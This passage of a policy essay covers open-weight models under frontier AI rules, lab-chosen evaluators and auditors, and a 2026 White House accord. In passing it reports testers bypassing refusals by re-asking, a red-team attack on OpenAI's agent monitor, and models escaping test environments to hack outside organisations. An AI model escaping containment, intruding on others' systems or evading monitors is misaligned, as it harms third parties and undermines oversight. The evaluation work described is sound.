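The open-source objection combines two complaints that need different remedies. One is that compliance takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety rules cost every developer $4 million a year for testers, lawyers, an auditor and staff. A company with $8 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million would spend 20 percent, which could easily exceed its profit. In practice the larger company would have more models to test, but even if it paid ten times as much, compliance would take only 0.5 percent of its revenue.

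This complaint was weak against SB 1047. The bill could have applied to the $20 million company only if investors had given it over $100 million to train one model, and the $4 million would then have been at most 4 percent of what it spent on computing. The complaint is stronger against a standard with a low threshold.

The other complaint is that some rules are designed for developers who run the model themselves. Once the weights are public, a developer can't comply with these rules however much it spends. The table sorts common standards by the kind of burden they create.

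| Standard | Can an open-weight developer meet it? | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Fixed cost |
| Test the model before release | Yes, but the tests should include copies without safeguards | Fixed cost |
| Hire an auditor every year | Yes | Fixed cost |
| Report safety incidents | Only those it hears about | Both |
| Protect the weights from theft | Until it publishes them | Fixed cost |
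| Screen requests and ban users | Only on a service it runs itself | Design |
| Repair a weak safeguard after release | Only in new copies | Design |
| Withdraw the model | Only its own copies | Design |

A requirement to label AI-generated content can create the same difficulty. California's SB 1000 calls for an embedded disclosure that is permanent or extremely hard to remove, but anyone who has a model's weights can remove the step that adds it. The bill qualifies this duty with "to the extent it is technically feasible". The Build, a personal blog, points out that this wording could mean either that open-weight models are exempt in practice or that publishing them is illegal.

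Legislators can remove many design burdens by limiting a duty to what the developer controls, as California's did with shutdown. They made that change because open-source developers and their allies could read the draft and object. The Standards Authority would start from the labs' existing commitments, which describe products that run on the labs' own servers. If a standards body copied Anthropic's safeguards against weapons, which include screening conversations and protecting the weights, it would shut out open-weight models even if no one intended it. SB 1047 carried a milder version of this risk because a court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models, and most of those companies were closed labs.

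The bill also gave the open-source community one of nine seats on a new state board, whose members could have no financial interest in any company the board regulated. The board would have had to approve any change to the computing threshold. This would have given the open-source community a small say in the issue that matters most to developers just below the threshold.

### Do the exemptions answer the objection?

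The simplest exemption, which Hassabis's proposal and SB 1047 both included, is for models below the frontier. It relieves most small developers of both kinds of burden, provided that somebody keeps the threshold up to date. SB 1047 let a state agency revise the threshold for training operations each year but fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. The Assembly committee noted that if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could cost less than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could then bring it under the law.

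Later state laws, including California's SB 53, apply their main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. This minimum directly addresses the fixed-cost complaint. But revenue is a crude measure of risk, especially for open-weight developers, because a company that gives away its main product may earn very little from a model that millions of people use. A revenue minimum also does not solve the design problem that developers cannot recall open-weight models once people have downloaded them. This is true even for Amazon, which had the leading American open-weight model at the end of 2026 and can easily afford auditors.

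Startups dispute that revenue minimums spare them the costs of compliance, according to *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026). One likely reason is that their customers may demand compliance anyway. A bank that buys AI from several companies, for example, may use the same contract for all of them and demand the safety documents that the law requires only of the largest. A startup that refuses may lose the sale. A statutory exemption cannot prevent this. A private standards body's rules could spread in the same way, through its members' customers, without any legislature deciding that they should.

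Still, a contract is easier to negotiate than a statute. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines has little reason to insist that the developer monitor its staff, and may have chosen the model to avoid such monitoring. So customers are more likely to pass on the fixed costs, such as audits and paperwork, than the duties that open-weight developers cannot meet.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models more directly. Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare some of the technical documentation required of others, as long as they publish the weights and basic information about the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth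 of the Californian figure. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents whether or not the weights are public.

The European exemption works well for a university or a small company with a modest model. It doesn't cover frontier models, so it doesn't resolve the dispute between the labs and their critics over those models. It helps only open-weight developers who stay below the frontier, and fewer of the leading ones now do.

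### How close open models are to the frontier

In 2024 Wiener could assure most open-source developers that the bill would never affect them. By late 2026 the best open models were close enough to the frontier to make that assurance doubtful. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score on an index of general ability and found the first publicly available closed model to match it. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier version of Fable had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

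Those figures compare released models, and the labs may have had better ones in private. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Some developers may be training their models to do well on tests they can see. An open model would probably look further behind the frontier on the held-out tests that Hassabis wants.

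Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are fairly consistent for hacking ability, where the danger is most immediate. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months, with a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, leading the open-weight models. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap had widened. The American government's testers at CAISI stressed the remaining gap and judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

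The most recent comparison suggests that the gap between restricted and downloadable models can be small on some tasks. In November the testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarised a report in WIRED. In the harder of two scenarios, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

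Whether a common standard covers these models depends on where it sets the threshold. Hassabis proposed a benchmark threshold with quarterly revisions, and a lag of two or three months behind the best closed models is about as long as the interval between revisions. An open model could count as a frontier model if it came out a week before a revision and be exempt if it came out a week after, although it would be equally dangerous either way. If the standards body raised the threshold every time the best model improved, it would keep exempting open models whose abilities had justified a full review of a closed model only months before. The best reason for letting the threshold rise is that defenders might have prepared in the meantime.

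A computing threshold could miss open-weight models. Raschka lists Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Ergo would have needed some 300 trillion tokens to reach the Californian threshold of 10²⁶, more than twenty times what OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, and about 30 trillion to reach the European one. The estimate leaves out later training by trial and error, which can add a good deal of computation. Even so, SB 1047 as written might not have covered Ergo, the best open-weight model in the United States, much as Newsom feared.

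### The case for including open models

The argument for applying frontier rules to open models is that their developers cannot recall them or keep their safeguards in place. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates safety, found an even larger difference between open and closed models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can fix the flaws for every user at once.

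Software makers sometimes publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users. Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3, an open model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed lab could ban a customer who did this, but Z.ai, GLM's developer, can ban users only from its own service.

In August 2026, the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly did not yet cover open models. If frontier rules permanently excluded open models, a developer could avoid every safety requirement by publishing its weights. This would encourage developers to choose the only form of release that can't be reversed.

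### The case for openness

Open weights also allow oversight without a standards body to organise it. AISI, CAISI, SaferAI and Epoch AI could all examine GLM without relying on its developer for continued access, and anyone who doubted their results could repeat the tests. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires the weights themselves. Like Nasdaq's public quotes, a published model gives outsiders a record to check. A closed lab's customers see only what the lab chooses to show them, and the lab can change the model at any time.

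Outside scrutiny of open-weight models has limits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counted 16 notable open releases, and none included a full account of its training data. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it had no reason to exaggerate this. Outsiders can test what such a model does, but they cannot easily find out why it does it or whether someone planted a hidden fault in the data.

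The argument about power is at least as important to critics of the labs' plan. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, pointed out to Observer after the June shutdown of Anthropic's models that no supplier can switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines. Open models also limit what the labs can charge. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

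Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. For a customer in Toronto or Berlin, this reduces the power of American labs partly by increasing the influence of Chinese ones, although a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker does later. The largest open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Many amateur criminals therefore can't run the model, but most of the people whom openness is supposed to free can't either, and must rent it from somebody else. Smaller models later bring similar abilities to ordinary hardware, after a delay that Epoch AI put at a year or less in 2025.

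Supporters of openness also reply to the security argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the stronger argument for institutions with old software and few engineers, though Hugging Face's experience shows that keeping capable models from the public would also keep them from some defenders.

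AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available to everyone. This suggests a narrower rule than a ban on open weights, which Washington debated and decided against in 2026, according to Mozilla. A developer would test its model with the safeguards removed. If the model had a specific dangerous ability, the developer would withhold the weights for a fixed period to give defenders time to respond.

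An American rule of this kind would delay Amazon more reliably than a developer in Beijing, and a dangerous Chinese model would still spread. The rule would do the most good if China adopted a similar one. Someone would also have to decide when the waiting period begins and ends. Closed labs would have a conflict of interest in making that decision, because their customers have one fewer cheap alternative while an open model is off the market.

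## Who pays the evaluators and auditors

Anyone can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer, but an outsider needs the lab's permission to examine a closed model before release, or the training that produced it. If outsiders with good access checked the labs' work and published what they found, it would matter less that the labs had written the standards. But a lab that chooses its checkers, pays them or edits their reports keeps much of the control it appears to give up.

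Evaluators test a model or review a lab's own tests, while auditors check whether the lab followed stated rules. The labs' arrangements in 2026 were mostly with evaluators, some of whom also check whether a lab keeps its commitments.

### Outsiders with desks at Anthropic

In his September essay, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic. On 15 October the company announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now had this access. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

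Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can make METR remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio therefore has the weakest publication rights even though it is reviewing one of the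 gravest risks, but Anthropic has said it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

The labs did not offer these terms readily. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Until then, METR had worked under weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Even an unused veto can influence reviewers, particularly if they hope the company will invite them back.

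### What readers could not see

Anthropic's power to redact mattered more in November. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

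METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The investigation began before the October arrangement, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. They also warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

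Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That reason is respectable, but the trade secret and the evidence of risk are largely the same information here, so even a narrow exemption for trade secrets could hide the evidence readers most need.

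Some of the evidence that got through is weak. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's randomised trials with software developers had led it to warn in an earlier review that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

The investigation may still have affected Anthropic's conduct. Five days after METR suggested that the July models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. METR may have had nothing to do with this, but it is presumably harder for a lab to keep saying it is just below a threshold after an outsider with access has publicly disagreed.

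### One review in detail

An earlier review gives a better idea of what an outside evaluator can do. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not automate research as a whole. The argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability.

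METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal critique of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. It also had material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The crucial survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Yet Anthropic used the answers to argue that the risk was very low.

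Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the respondents, but noted that following up only with those who gave higher answers could bias the result. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

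METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that the company's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which no credible report had appeared of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that without this outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information. Before release, when the judgment mattered most, METR would not have had months of public use to rely on and might well have reached a different conclusion.

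METR also had only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate Anthropic's assumption that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence from the public report. The review began on 6 March and METR published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

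Anthropic could have vetoed this review too, and it counts in the company's favour that it let METR publish such criticism. The criticism suggests that METR was not writing to please Anthropic. The review also shows how much an outsider can contribute without technical access to a model, since most of the faults METR found were in a questionnaire.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On the day Amodei's essay was published, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. In early October, before it had signed an agreement to do so, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

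METR had investigated, for OpenAI, the break-in at Hugging Face and published a detailed report in late August. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that someone at the company told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believed he was actually fired for warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

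Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three fired researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

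OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and declined to discuss individual cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that the Wall Street Journal's sources had mentioned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation.

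Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss people who break confidentiality rules, but it can also use those rules as a pretext. Either way, the remaining staff have reason to be more careful around evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. A written rule about what staff may share would help both sides. Anthropic has one that lets employees speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about the excluded categories.

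Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to work less with METR, but OpenAI and METR continued to work together. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

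These agreements give evaluators access based on what each evaluation needs. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried this in testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He seems right, because access for one project is narrower than an employee's and ends with the project.

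Apollo may not publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also means that a worried employee cannot count on Apollo to make their concerns public. Only days after the dismissals became public, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

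### METR's donors and Accenture's business

Critics of METR focus on its ties to Anthropic. The American Conservative alleged that part of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence.

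METR says it is funded mainly by donations, from sources including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it does use a significant amount of free access to the labs' models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

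METR's list of supporters does not name Open Philanthropy, but the list is incomplete. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which housed METR's team until the team became a separate organisation in 2023. That is a small sum beside METR's current funding. The personal connection is more awkward, because Karnofsky co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and METR was its outside reviewer. The report argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of sabotage.

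METR's criticism of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that these ties have not made METR docile, but they are still a good reason to have a second evaluator without them. Replacing all of METR's donors would not address a more fundamental objection from the blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator has much closer commercial ties to the company. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead it. The work covers attacking models to find dangerous behaviour, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture expects to do similar work for other developers.

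Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ITPro adds that the money is for expanding capacity in this field, so the figure is neither a fee nor a fixed commitment. The American Conservative appears to have misread the deal when it described Anthropic as paying Accenture $1 billion. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but said the money should in the long run come from pooled or government sources.

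On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture fails the condition on other business. In December 2025 it had formed a business group with Anthropic, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude and help sell it to large companies. A damaging report on Claude's safety would make those sales harder.

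Karpf doubts that any evaluator can remain independent under such conditions. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that banks listen because they fear heavy fines. He expects evaluators to sit beside Anthropic employees who have similar skills but earn several times as much, and eventually to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the evaluators instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

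He is right about banks, but his conclusion that monitoring doesn't work without government force is too strong, since METR exposed a misleading survey result without any power to punish. METR could do no more than expose it, however, and Anthropic remained free to ignore the accompanying advice. The Andersen comparison fits Accenture better than METR, because Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron.

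### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

These arguments about incentives are plausible, but good evidence on them is rare. The best comes from a field experiment on factories in western India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator, which could order a plant to close. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent were.

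The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a different system for two years. They made several changes together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that plants could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers visited some plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
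- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some worked for plants under both the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore cannot explain the result.

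Plants under the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The plants evidently expected honest audit reports to get them into trouble.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. It also did not test honest auditing without a regulator, because all the plants faced the same legal limits and penalties. Those penalties did little where auditors concealed violations. This qualifies Karpf's argument, since a government's power to punish does not help much if the people who gather the evidence work for the company it might punish.

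### When bond issuers pay for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies went in the opposite direction, from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made the change around 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors for corporate ratings until 1974. For a few years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but different parties paid them.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared those ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Before 1974, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The payment systems weren't assigned at random, but any other explanation would require something else to have changed at Standard & Poor's at the same time.

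The consequences were far worse once the agencies began rating complicated mortgage securities. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' fees do not explain all of this, because many investors with strong reasons to be careful also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. But every agency knew that a bank that disliked its opinion could take its business to another agency.

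The rating agencies had spent most of a century building reputations for accuracy, but this did not restrain them, because a bad rating took years to come to light while a lost customer reduced the next quarter's revenue. Defenders of lab-chosen evaluators could argue today that concern for reputation will restrain them too. But an evaluator who wrongly reassures the public about an AI model may never face the consequences, since most risky models will not cause a catastrophe.

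In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which an independent board would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, much as auditors were assigned to plants in Gujarat. The Commission completed the study but never set up the system.

### Building an audit profession for AI

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent auditing of frontier labs but does not perform audits itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information.

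The proposal has four assurance levels that indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lowest, auditors would examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they would verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. METR's review of the February report would probably be near the bottom, since METR depended on documents and summaries that Anthropic supplied. Such a label would help the public, who otherwise hear only that outsiders have looked at a model.

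Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will demand audits before the law requires them. Pressure from insurers already gives the nuclear industry's peer inspections some of their force. But the credit rating agencies also had customers who demanded ratings, and many of them wanted high ones, so market demand for audits does not ensure that the audits are honest.

Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. Anthropic already favours pooled funding in principle, and money is not the obstacle. Its expected investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, compared with the $71 million METR raised in its best recent half-year. If the labs paid similar sums into a fund they did not control, evaluators could also offer salaries closer to the labs', which would partly answer Karpf's worry about staff leaving for the labs.

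Random assignment is harder for AI because so few evaluators exist. Gujarat had enough similarly trained auditors to make them interchangeable, but a lottery in AI might send software specialists to judge a biological weapons test. A more practical system would have an independent body keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk and choose from it. The lab could object to a conflict of interest but could not pick the replacement. The labs' planned Standards Authority would be a poor choice for this job because the companies being evaluated would still choose their evaluators, but jointly instead of individually.

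Back-checks would suit some tests. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model failed 95 of 100 tasks related to making a pathogen. A second team could repeat 20 of them on the same version of the model, including a copy without safeguards, and compare the results. Judgments such as whether a model would try to escape human control are much harder to repeat. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about verifying and auditing before the science can support it. No settled methods exist for measuring that kind of risk, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

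Auditors could start with a lab's precise claims, checking whether it ran its tests on schedule, logged the work it promised to log, and told its board about any failed test. Such an audit would show whether the lab keeps its commitments, but not whether a model is safe.

Access remains the weakest point. Labs have good reason to be cautious, since evaluators are attractive targets for spies and thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Strict security requirements for evaluators would meet that concern without giving labs control over who examines them.

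A factory in Gujarat had to undergo an audit whether or not it liked the auditor, but Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in by agreement. Anthropic's procedures do not always require outside review of a report. When Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one for the August report, though METR later reviewed parts of the report under separate arrangements. A lab that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can decline to renew the agreement. Paying evaluators centrally and assigning them impartially would not prevent this unless the lab also had to admit whoever was assigned.

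## The White House accord of 2026 and other brokered pledges

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies promised President Trump that each company would have an outside auditor check its safety controls. They had no legal duty to do this and took on none by signing. Governments often take this middle course with AI, bringing companies together to make a public promise that the companies remain free to break. The White House did so in 2023, and France and King Charles III of Britain each sponsored a version before the end of 2026.

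### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.) Six executives signed it with Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

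1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
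4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might "over time" make sense to turn the four steps into law.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause on hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models got beyond their test environments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before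 the company's models began hacking outsiders. If so, people at OpenAI had already noticed the danger, and a board committee that heard from them directly might have helped, provided its members were willing to overrule the executives.

The accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution establishes who can overrule whom, and the accord gives no one outside a company the power to overrule that company.

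Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC as one of three vice chairs. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, not to enforce the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report, and asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report should therefore come in February 2027, after the companies' first deadlines.

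### The December deadlines

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met representatives of all six companies, and that evening the White House published the deadlines they had agreed on (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
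| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines are in an awkward order. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work without finished rules to check against. Starting early lets the auditor point out gaps while the company is still writing the standards, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped write. The board committee should meet by the day the standards are due. By then it can confirm that the company has hired people and written documents, but probably not that the controls work. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

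The auditor's task is also narrower than the White House's statement suggests. According to the statement, which CNA quoted, the internal team and the auditor monitor "model safety". Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". If a company's only control against hacking were a test one week before release, it could pass the audit by running every test on time, even if a model had escaped from its training environment months earlier. Certification in the chemical industry had a similar weakness.

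### Who holds the four powers

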